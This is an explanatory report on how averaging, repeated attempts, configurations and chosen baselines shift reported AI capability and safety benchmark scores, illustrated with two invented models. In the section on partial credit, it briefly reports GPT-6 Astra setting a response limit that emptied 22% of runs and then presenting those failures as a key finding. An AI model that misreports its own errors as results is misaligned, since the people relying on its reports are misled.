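# How averaging, repeated attempts and chosen comparisons change reported AI capability and safety scores

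## What a headline evaluation number is made of

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Software gives the model a set of problems, collects its responses and scores them. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of problems, so that different people can run it on different models. Developers publish benchmark results when they release a model, and most readers see each result as a single percentage, such as 79% on a coding benchmark or a 2% attack success rate (roughly, the share of attacks that get the model to misbehave). This headline number summarizes hundreds or thousands of scored responses. Someone decided which responses to count and how to combine them, and other defensible decisions could have changed the number by many points.

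### From attempts to a table

The smallest unit that gets a score is an item, such as one exam question or one software bug to fix. Items that test the same thing form a task. Each try by the model at an item is an attempt. Because language models choose their words partly at random, a model may solve an item once and fail it the next time, so evaluators often collect several attempts per item. The model works under a configuration: the reasoning effort allowed, the wording of the prompt, the tools, the safeguards, and the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions during the test. Elsewhere, an item is called a "task" in many agent benchmarks and a "sample" in some software.

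The raw product is a table with one row per attempt. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing models, uses columns for the item, the model and the score, with optional ones for the subset and the repeat. A few invented rows, with a column added for the configuration, might look like this:

| Item | Task | Model | Configuration | Attempt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Algebra | A | high effort | 1 | 1 |
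| 17 | Algebra | A | high effort | 2 | 0 |
| 17 | Algebra | A | low effort | 1 | 0 |
| 18 | Algebra | A | high effort | 1 | 1 |

Such tables grow quickly. A benchmark of 500 items, with eight attempts at each of three effort levels, produces 12,000 rows for one model.

Evaluation software turns the rows into a headline number in three steps. It scores each response, reduces repeated attempts to one score per item, and aggregates the items into one figure. The names of the steps (score, reduce and aggregate) come from *Scoring & Metrics*, the guide to lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks. By default, that program keeps the first attempt and drops the others. The UK AI Security Institute's software, Inspect, averages the attempts by default, according to Inspect's *Scoring Metrics*. Both defaults estimate the success rate on a single attempt, but averaging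 gives a less noisy estimate.

Other settings at that step change what the score measures. Suppose a model solves an item on two attempts out of five. The item scores 0.4 if the attempts are averaged, 0 if the most common score is used, and 1 if the maximum is used. Inspect offers all three, along with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Its list of results shows one number per evaluation, which is the first metric of the first score unless the evaluator chooses another. The headline number can therefore depend on the order in which a programmer listed the metrics.

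### The complaint about aggregate scores

Few readers see the table once the average has been calculated. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues objected to this on two grounds in their 2023 *Science* article, *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*.

Burnell and colleagues wrote that an average conceals where a system fails. Their example was a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. The 90% was correct, but anyone deciding whether to deploy the program needed the other two figures more. They added that the average also depended on the mix of faces in the test. With only light-skinned faces, accuracy would have been much higher without any change in the program.

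Burnell and colleagues also objected that researchers rarely released the score for every item, which outsiders would need to produce such breakdowns themselves. A 2018 analysis had found that only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results. Burnell and colleagues asked researchers to break results down by the features that affect performance, to explain how they aggregated the results, and to release both item-level scores and information about the items. They also wanted benchmarks that vary those features systematically. They acknowledged that labelling items takes work and that small slices of data can show patterns by chance.

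Part of this has since become official advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that summary statistics are "insufficient on their own" and that evaluators should retain full logs. This is a weaker demand than publishing the logs. The research group Epoch AI publishes logs for most of the benchmarks it runs itself, including the model's full output on each item.

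### The decisions in order

Evaluators make six decisions to get from the table to the headline number: which items to include, how to weight them, how many attempts to make and how to combine them, which configuration to report, which version of the model to report, and which baseline to compare the result with.

The choice of items can affect a score even on a fixed benchmark, because evaluators do not always run all of it. According to Epoch AI's account of how benchmarking works in practice, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, because of trouble with the test infrastructure. A model that solved 334 of those 477 would score 70.0%. On the full 500, it could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the 23 missing problems it solved.

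Even a plain average involves a choice of weights. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, averaged scores across tasks. Burnell and colleagues pointed out that a task on understanding sports therefore counted as much as one on causal reasoning. Averaging over items instead would give more weight to tasks with more items.

How many times evaluators run a benchmark depends on how much it costs to run. According to Epoch AI, they usually run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, between 8 and 32 times and average the results. They may run a benchmark only once if each item takes an agent hours to finish.

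The largest measured differences come from configuration. On simple question-and-answer tests, prompt wording now matters little. When Epoch AI varied prompts and sampling settings for one open model on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which was no more than the variation it saw with a single implementation. Configuration matters more on agent benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's result by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15%. On tau-bench, which tests agents that deal with simulated customers, the developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between two programming interfaces to its model. Outsiders often cannot find the cause of such gaps. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points,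 over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the difference to evaluation settings but could not say which ones, because those who report scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is.

The scores in the results table that OpenAI published with its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 depend on many of these decisions. Each score is "the maximum at any effort", so neighbouring figures may come from different effort levels. On one security benchmark, OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5% under a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. The model version is a separate decision. On two benchmarks, the figures listed under Claude Fable come from Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in its table differs slightly from the one in ordinary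 ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI disclosed all of this in notes beneath the table, but readers who see one of the percentages in a news story or chart will not have those notes.

The baseline is the result a score is compared with, which may come from a rival model, an earlier version of the same model or a group of people. A different baseline can make the same score look higher or lower.

### What it means for a number to flatter

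A headline number is flattering when it is calculated correctly but leads readers to believe more than the full results support. The face classifier's 90% was flattering if a buyer assumed it held for everyone. Whether a number is flattering therefore depends on the claim it is used to support and on what the reader knows. For example, the highest score across effort levels is a fair measure of how well a model can do, but it is flattering if readers take it as the score to expect at the setting they use.

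The word isn't meant as an accusation. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that a long series of reasonable choices can mislead even when nobody is seeking a particular result. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary first number to pull later estimates towards it, varying the model family, the prompt, the handling of outliers and other choices. Some versions showed strong human-like anchoring in language models, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. The paper is about behavioural experiments, and it grants that benchmarks leave less freedom because their test sets and metrics are fixed. That is true of the items and the scoring but much less true of the configuration, as the swings on SWE-bench Verified show.

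Whether a high or low score looks better also depends on the claim. A high score supports a claim about capability, but a low one usually supports a claim about good behaviour, so OpenAI marks most of the alignment rows in its table "lower is better". On its internal test of safety in computer use, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22.0%. Even on a single hacking benchmark, a high score supports the claim that a model is useful to security teams, while a low score supports the claim that it is too weak to be dangerous. OpenAI lifted the six-hour time limit when it ran its own models on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym, to see their full abilities. Keeping the limit would suit someone arguing that a model is harmless.

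### Sampling noise and the standard error

Some of the movement in a score is luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar items that the evaluator could have used. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. When every item scores 0 or 1, and a model gets a share p of n independent items right, it is

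SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For 500 items and a score of 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) = 0.0194, or about 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so here it runs from roughly 71% to 79%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

Comparisons are noisier than single scores. If two models each score about 75% on separate sets of 500 items, the standard error of the gap between them is √(1.9² + 1.9²), or 2.7 points, and a gap of less than about 5.4 points could easily be due to chance. Testing both models on the same items reduces this error because they tend to get the same ones wrong. If their item scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap is 1.9 points by Miller's formula for paired results.

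Even very large benchmarks can fail to separate models with similar scores. Chandrahas reanalysed a 2024 table of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three (of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not statistically significant after a correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not compare the models' answers question by question. A paired test, which uses those comparisons, might have found some of the three gaps significant.

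Chance affects a score through both the choice of items and the model's answers, and repeated attempts reduce only the effect of chance in the answers. In an example by Miller, the model's chance of success is spread evenly across items from 0 to 1. Two attempts per item then cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Related items increase the standard error. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong. Allowing for this roughly tripled the standard error in Miller's data, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

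How much noise is relevant depends on the question. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of items from accuracy on the wider universe of similar items. The 1.9 points above apply to the wider universe. For the fixed set, only the randomness of the model's answers counts, so the uncertainty is smaller. Neither figure reflects the six decisions, because the formula takes the items, the weights and the configuration as given. A score can therefore have a tiny standard error and still make the model look better than it is.

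### Two invented models

The effect of those decisions is easiest to see when luck plays no part. This example uses an invented suite of 100 items, split into three tasks of 80, 15 and 5 items, and two invented models, A and B. The first table gives the number of items each model solves with one attempt per item, averaged over a very large number of runs.

| Task | Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
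| Large | 80 | 72 | 60 |
| Medium | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Small | 5 | 1 | 3 |

A is stronger on the large task, and B on the other two. The models also differ in how consistent they are when they try the same item again. The second table sorts the same 100 items by how often each model solves them.

| How often the model solves the item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 64 items | 70 items |
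| Half the time | 30 items | 4 items |
| Never | 6 items | 26 items |

Model A can solve all but a few items, but it solves 30 of them only about half the time. Model B nearly always gets the same result on an item across attempts, solving 70 every time and failing 26 every time. Either model can lead, depending on how an evaluator weights the tasks and combines the attempts.

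## Averaging over items or over tasks

Once every item has a score, an evaluator has to decide how much each one counts. Most evaluators count every item equally or every task equally.

Suppose a benchmark has T tasks, task t has nₜ items, and a model solves a share pₜ of them. Then

per-item average = Σ nₜpₜ / Σ nₜ

per-task average = Σ pₜ / T

Machine-learning papers often call these the micro-average and the macro-average.

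Model A solves 90% of the large task, 40% of the medium one and 20% of the small one. Model B solves 75%, 60% and 60%. Averaged over items, A leads by 79% to 72%, because the large task supplies 80 of the 100 items. Averaged over tasks, B leads by 65% to 50%. Each task carries a third of the weight in this second average, so one item in the small task counts as much as 16 in the large one.

### What each average estimates

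The per-item average estimates the chance that a model solves an item picked at random from the whole benchmark. It is the right figure when the mix of items matches the mix of work the model will be given. For example, a company that tests models on 100 requests sampled from its own support queue wants this average.

The per-item average also doesn't depend on how the benchmark's designers divide the items into tasks. If they split the large task into two tasks of 40 items each, and each model had the same success rate on both, A's per-task average would rise from 50% to 60% and B's from 65% to 67.5%, halving B's lead even though neither model's answers had changed.

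The per-task average estimates the chance of success on a random item from a randomly chosen task. It makes sense when the tasks measure separate abilities and the number of items in each is arbitrary. For example, a subject may have 80 questions only because an old question bank existed, and it should not dominate the score for that reason.

People who know their mix of work can choose their own weights. Suppose a buyer's work outside the large task splits three to one between the other two tasks, as it does in the benchmark. Then A is the better choice if more than 62.5% of the buyer's work resembles the large task, and B is better if less than that does. Investment firms face a similar choice between asset-weighted and equal-weighted returns, as do safety testers who average results over several settings.

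### Small tasks and related items

The per-task average is usually noisier, because it gives a lot of weight to tasks with few items. Suppose the counts for A and B came from a single run, on items drawn at random within each task. The standard errors are

per-item: √( Σ nₜpₜ(1 − pₜ) ) / Σ nₜ

per-task: √( Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ)/nₜ ) / T

For A, these are 3.4 points per item and 7.4 points per task, and for B they are 4.4 and 8.6. The five items of the small task account for about two thirds of the variance in A's per-task average. Solving one more of them would add 1 point to A's per-item average and 6.7 points to its per-task average. If the two models had run on separate sets of items, neither A's 7-point lead nor B's 15-point lead would be statistically significant.

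Related items, such as DROP's questions about a shared passage, increase both standard errors. If every pair of items in an n-item task has correlation ρ, the variance of the task's score grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, the large task's 80 items give about as much precision as nine independent ones. The standard error of A's per-item average then rises from 3.4 to 8.6 points, and that of its per-task average from 7.4 to 10.2. The per-item average loses most of its advantage in precision, which came from treating the 80 items as independent.

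These figures are calculated with the three tasks held fixed. Estimating how the models would do on tasks outside the benchmark also requires allowing for the spread between tasks. A's task scores range from 20% to 90%, so its per-task average has a standard error of about 21 points. B's range from 60% to 75%, so its standard error is about 5 points. Three tasks are too few to estimate either standard error well, and adding items to the same tasks would barely help.

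### METR's square-root weighting

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, uses a compromise between the two averages in its best-known measure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of work, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed with a given probability. Most of the problems are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR calls each problem a "task" and each group of similar problems a "family", but this report calls the problems items and the groups tasks.

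METR weights each item by 1/√n, where n is the number of items in its task, so the task's total weight is √n. METR's tasks contain between 1 and 20 items, so a 20-item task counts about 4.5 times as much as a one-item task. It would count 20 times as much in a per-item average and the same in a per-task average.

Applied to the two invented models, this rule gives B a narrow lead, 69% to 67%. No statistical principle requires the square root, and raising task size to the power 0.6 instead of 0.5 would produce a tie. But there is a reason to choose a weighting between counting every task equally and counting every item equally. If all tasks measured the same ability equally well, the least noisy weight for a task with n items would be n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). This equals n when the items are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 1 when a model always gets them all right or all wrong (ρ = 1). Real items fall between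 those extremes.

The weighting had only a moderate effect in 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons calculated from overall success rates alone were usually within 25% of those from the full method, and METR thought the weighting explained most of the difference. METR still used square-root weighting in March 2026, with about 230 items in about 80 tasks. That month, METR (2026) analysed its own modelling choices and found that dropping the weighting changed the results by less than 10%.

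METR also allows for related items in its confidence intervals. It repeatedly redraws whole tasks at random, then items within them, then attempts, and recalculates the horizon each time. This keeps related items together and makes the intervals wider than they would be if every item were independent.

### The success threshold

The choice of success probability has a far larger effect. METR models a model's chance of success on an item of length t as σ(β(log h − log t)). Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as the work gets longer. The horizon for any success probability p is then

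p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is simply h. At 80% it equals 1/4, and the horizon is shorter.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models reached a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new, harder set of items. In METR's March analysis, Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.59. The same curve would give a horizon of about 18 minutes at 90% and about 20 seconds at 99%. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short items and the result would be more sensitive to broken items and to the method.

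The gap between the thresholds was smaller for an earlier model, GPT-5, which had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR results that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold and the 80% horizon less than threefold, although METR describes the trends at the two thresholds as very similar. Changes in method may explain part of the discrepancy. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 items to 228 in January and corrected an error in its curve fitting in March.

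A 50% horizon can also mislead readers into thinking that the model has an even chance of success on every item. On items that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Occasional failures on very easy items make the fitted curve shallower, which raises a model's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on items shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

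The longest time-horizon estimates rest on few items. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 items in the 2025 suite were one to four hours long, the range in which the leading models were then advancing. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. When METR left out the items it had made public, that horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. Five machine-learning research problems accounted for almost all of the drop, and METR saw no sign that the model had memorised them.

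The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the items take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in horizon can also be harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rises between items of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

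### Partial credit and finished work

Scoring longer pieces of work also involves a choice of weights, because graders must decide how much credit to give a model for a partly finished job. Epoch AI tests models on assignments from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October 2026 round covered six models and 11 assignments. Graders check each result against criteria they would apply to an employee, and the score is the share of criteria met.

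In the November round described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 had a clear lead when partial credit was given, averaging 82% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 65%. None of the six models met the full standard on any assignment, so all six score zero on a pass/fail count.

A month earlier, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had argued in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% "is still a failed task". The leading models in that round also averaged 65%, and every result would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it. Models may also earn most of their credit on the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A report with that mistake can be useless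 even if it meets many criteria.

Partial credit can rise for a long time while the pass rate stays near zero, and then the pass rate climbs quickly. Suppose an assignment has ten criteria and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% per criterion, it meets all ten in 1.3% of assignments. At 82% it does so in 14%, and at 95% in 60%. Real criteria are not independent, but the same pattern holds generally.

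The zero also depends on which assignments are in the test. Epoch AI had removed a basic charting assignment because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If the assignment had stayed in, at least one model would probably have passed an assignment.

Pass/fail scoring suits a buyer who cannot use unfinished work. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, counts a project only if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. When the test was released, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported pass rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Partial credit is more useful to someone who has staff to finish the job, or who wants to see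 progress before any model passes.

### Composite indexes

A composite index averages whole benchmarks, so its score also depends on how they are weighted. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines nine sets of evaluations in its Intelligence Index, and that Fable 5.2 scores 65 on it. If the nine counted equally, a gain of nine points on one of them would raise the index by one point. With unequal weights, the same gain could raise it by more or less, so readers need to know the weights to interpret a one-point change.

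A point may also mean different things on different components. *All evaluations*, Artificial Analysis' list of its tests, includes an office-software benchmark that scores agents on the share of objectives they complete without breaking a rule. It also includes a legal benchmark that checks each document against a set of criteria and against its sources for invented facts.

Choosing a benchmark's components also sets weights, since anything left out gets a weight of zero. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) described a benchmark of 206 items in 11 domains where they expect the best AI models to matter most. They included chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government and real estate. They consider it a mistake to choose domains by their share of the economy, as some other benchmarks do. Their selection is defensible for tracking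 frontier models, but poor for estimating AI's effect on the average worker.

These choices change the order of the leading models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, ahead of Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that the two tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and that Astra was three points behind on Artificial Analysis's index. Astra was 17 points behind on Epoch AI's own work assignments.

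A model that leads on an overall index can also trail on some of the benchmarks in it. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported Epoch index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A company choosing a coding assistant would want the software engineering scores.

Many indexes first rescale their components to make easy and hard benchmarks comparable, and the result depends on the reference points. Suppose an older model scored 70% on the large task and 0% on the other two, and an index measures how much of the gap between the older model's score and 100% each new model closes. A's 90% on the large task becomes 67%, and B's 75% becomes 17%. The per-task averages become 42% for A and 46% for B, so using the older model as the reference cuts B's lead from 15 points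 to about 3.

Mean win rates depend on which other models are in the comparison. To calculate one, an evaluator finds the share of rival models that a model beats on each task, then averages those shares over the tasks. With only A and B, B wins two tasks out of three and leads by 67% to 33%. Suppose the evaluator adds model C, which scores 85%, 33% and 0% on the large, medium and small tasks, and model D, which scores 80%, 27% and 0%. Both beat B on the large task and lose to A and B on the other two. A's mean win rate rises to 78% while B's stays at 67%, so A takes the lead even though neither model's results have changed.

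A missing component can have a similar effect. If nobody ran A on the small task and the index averaged the available results, A's score would rise from 50% to 65%, level with B's. Counting the missing result as zero would give A 43%, and filling it in with B's score would give 63%. The effect is smaller in an index with more components, but it can still exceed the gaps between leading models. In an equally weighted index of nine benchmarks, a model with an index score of 65 would gain almost 6 points if a benchmark on which it scored 20 were left out.

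Some indexes fit a statistical model that jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability, instead of taking a simple average. Missing scores then distort the results less, if an AI model's scores on other benchmarks are a good guide to the missing ones. That assumption holds less well for an AI model that is much better at mathematics than at software engineering.

### Weights as incentives

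Developers train their models to do well on benchmarks, so the weights also influence what gets better. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, treated this as a game between a benchmark designer and an AI lab. The designer announces the weights. The lab then spends effort on whatever raises its weighted score most cheaply, while trying to avoid the risk that a costly training run won't pay off. Knowing this, the designer chooses the weights that bring the greatest benefit to society after subtracting the cost of the effort and the risk. The best weights are

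v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

Here w is the value to society of improvement on each item, M describes how readily effort improves the items (including effort that improves several at once), Σ is the noise in the results, and r is the lab's aversion to risk. For a single item, the formula reduces to v* = xw / (x + rs), where x is how easily the item improves and s is its noise. With w, x and r all equal to 1, an item with noise of 0.25 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with noise of 1 gets 0.5. Items count for less when they are noisy or hard to improve. If the lab doesn't mind risk, r is zero and each item can count for its value to society.

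Haupt and colleagues looked for evidence on all three quantities in OLMES, a collection of multiple-choice benchmarks. They estimated value from a survey that asked 1,500 workers where they wanted AI to take over or assist. For every mathematics item in the analysis, at least one general-knowledge item scored higher on workers' preferences. Supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, was the cheapest way to improve scores on half the items. Weighting all items equally would therefore tend to steer a lab towards those items and away from ones that need more expensive pretraining.

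The theoretical model assumes a single lab, but with two competing labs only the constant r in the formula changes. Counting only workers' preferences matters more, because it leaves out consumers, scientific users and safety. The low ranking of mathematics follows partly from that choice. The evidence on improvement and noise came from AI models with 4 billion and 410 million parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and Haupt and colleagues could not tell which way this biased the results. The theoretical model also does not cover labs that choose which benchmarks to report.

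The model's purpose also differs from a buyer's. It gives zero weight to an item that no training can improve, since rewarding that item changes nothing, but a buyer may need to know whether an AI model can do it. The model gives good reason to think that equal weights are not neutral, but Haupt and colleagues did not calculate a final set of weights to replace them.

### Checking an average

The simplest check is to calculate both averages. If both models ran on the same items and one leads on every task, that model leads under any set of weights. If the two averages favour different models, the evaluator should report both, along with the results for each task. The report for A and B below gives one standard error after each figure, the convention Epoch AI uses in its main benchmark charts. The errors assume a single run on independent items.

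| | Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large task | 80 | 90% ± 3 | 75% ± 5 |
| Medium task | 15 | 40% ± 13 | 60% ± 13 |
| Small task | 5 | 20% ± 18 | 60% ± 22 |
| Per-item average | 100 | 79% ± 3 | 72% ± 4 |
| Per-task average | 100 | 50% ± 7 | 65% ± 9 |

Judging from the table, A is probably better at the kind of work in the large task, and B's advantage elsewhere is based on only 20 items. Adding items to the two smaller tasks would do more to settle the comparison than averaging the existing scores differently.

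## Counting several attempts at the same item

The ranking of models A and B can also change when an evaluator gives them several attempts at each item. On a single attempt, A solves 79% of the 100 invented items and B solves 72%. With four attempts, A solves 92% of the items at least once and B solves 74%. But A solves only 66% of the items on all four attempts, while B solves 70%. These figures are all correct, but they differ in how the evaluator combines the attempts into one result, and above all in who or what picks the answer that counts.

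### Who picks the answer

The simplest measure is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Evaluators often average it over several runs, counting every attempt equally instead of selecting the best one.

With majority vote, the evaluator collects k answers to an item and submits the most common one, without needing to know which answer is right. This works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but poorly for computer programs, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. Voting helps more when the wrong answers differ from each other. Suppose A makes five attempts at each of the 30 items it solves half the time. If its wrong attempts at an item all give the same answer, the vote is right half the time and A's score stays at 79%. If its wrong answers all differ, two right answers are enough to win, and the score rises to about 89%.

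One option in Inspect is to take the most common score, which can give a different result from majority vote. If a model gives the right answer twice and three different wrong answers once each, majority vote picks the right answer, but the most common score is 0.

In best-of-k, the model produces k answers and a selector picks one for scoring. The selector can be a second model, a set of tests, a person or the first model's own confidence. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k answers is right. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) described it as best-of-k with an oracle as the selector, meaning one that already knows the test results and so can always pick a right answer if there is one. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed, so it needs no selector.

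| Measure | An item counts as solved if | Who or what picks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | a single attempt succeeds | nobody |
| Majority vote | the most common answer is right | a count of the answers |
| Best-of-k | the selected answer is right | the selector |
| pass@k | any of k answers is right | the grader, which knows the right answer |
| pass^k | all k answers are right | nobody |

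The selector only matters when some of the k answers are right and others wrong. If it picks a right answer in a share s of those mixed cases, then

best-of-k score = pass^k + s × (pass@k − pass^k)

For A with four attempts, this is about 66% + 26% × s. Picking at random is right in half of the mixed cases, so it gives 79%, the same as a single attempt. A selector that is right in 80% of them gives 87%. Only a perfect selector would reach A's pass@4 of 92%.

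Real selectors can fall far short of that. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, an early OpenAI coding model, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. It solved 37.7% of them with one attempt. With 100 attempts, at least one program passed the tests on 77.5% of problems. When the researchers submitted only the program to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token (a word or part of one), the score was 44.5%. The improvement over a single attempt was about a sixth of what a perfect selector would have achieved. Using the total log-probability instead of the average sometimes did slightly worse than picking at random.

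### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

The simplest way to measure pass@5 is to make five attempts at each item and check whether any succeeds. The result is correct on average but noisy, because each item contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues therefore made 200 attempts per problem and used all of them.

Suppose a model makes n attempts at an item and c succeed. Imagine drawing k of the n attempts at random, without putting any back. There are C(n, k) ways to do this, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In C(n − c, k) of them, every attempt drawn is a failure. The share of draws with at least one success is therefore

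pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The evaluator then averages this over the items. If fewer than k attempts at an item failed, every draw includes a success and the estimate for that item is 1. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is neither too high nor too low on average. Any k of the n attempts are k independent attempts, so each possible draw contains a success with exactly the probability the evaluator wants to estimate, and averaging over the draws doesn't change the expected value.

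With 10 attempts, 3 successes and k = 5, C(7, 5) = 21 of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible sets of five attempts contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. A naive formula based on the observed success rate of 30% gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83.2%. In effect, this is drawing with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn several times.

The naive figure would be right if the model's true chance of success were 30%. But the evaluator knows only that 3 attempts out of 10 succeeded, and another 10 might have produced 1 success or 5. If the true chance is 30% and the evaluator repeats the set of 10 attempts many times, the naive formula gives 76.0% on average, while the unbiased estimator averages the true value, 83.2%.

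The same reasoning gives an estimator for pass^k. Of the C(n, k) possible draws, C(c, k) contain only successes, so

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22.2%. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power (0.8⁵) gives 32.8%. On average, such naive formulas understate pass@k and overstate pass^k, so they make a model look more consistent than it is.

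Both estimators assume the attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that n should be reasonably large relative to k, and criticises counting the test cases for one program as if they were separate attempts. A program that passes 3 of its 10 tests would get a "pass@5" of 91.7%, even though it is a single failed attempt.

A worse mistake is to put the average for a whole benchmark into the naive formula. B's 72% would give a pass@4 of 1 − 0.28⁴, or 99.4%. The true figure is 74%, because B fails 26 of the items on every attempt.

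### Why the spread across items matters

Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different scores on repeated attempts. A model with a 79% chance of solving each item would have a pass@4 of 99.8% and a pass^4 of 39%. A model that always solved 79 of 100 items and never solved the other 21 would score 79% on both.

For two attempts, the effect of the spread is exact. Let m be the average chance of success across items and v the variance of those chances. Then

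pass@2 = 1 − (1 − m)² − v

pass^2 = m² + v

A wider spread lowers pass@2 and raises pass^2 by the same amount. The variance is 0.091 for A and 0.192 for B, because nearly all of B's items are certain successes or certain failures. On pass^2, B's wider spread almost offsets A's higher average, and B leads on pass^3 and beyond.

| Attempts (k) | A, pass@k | B, pass@k | A, pass^k | B, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
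| 1 | 79.0% | 72.0% | 79.0% | 72.0% |
| 2 | 86.5% | 73.0% | 71.5% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 90.3% | 73.5% | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 92.1% | 73.8% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 94.0% | 74.0% | 64.0% | 70.0% |

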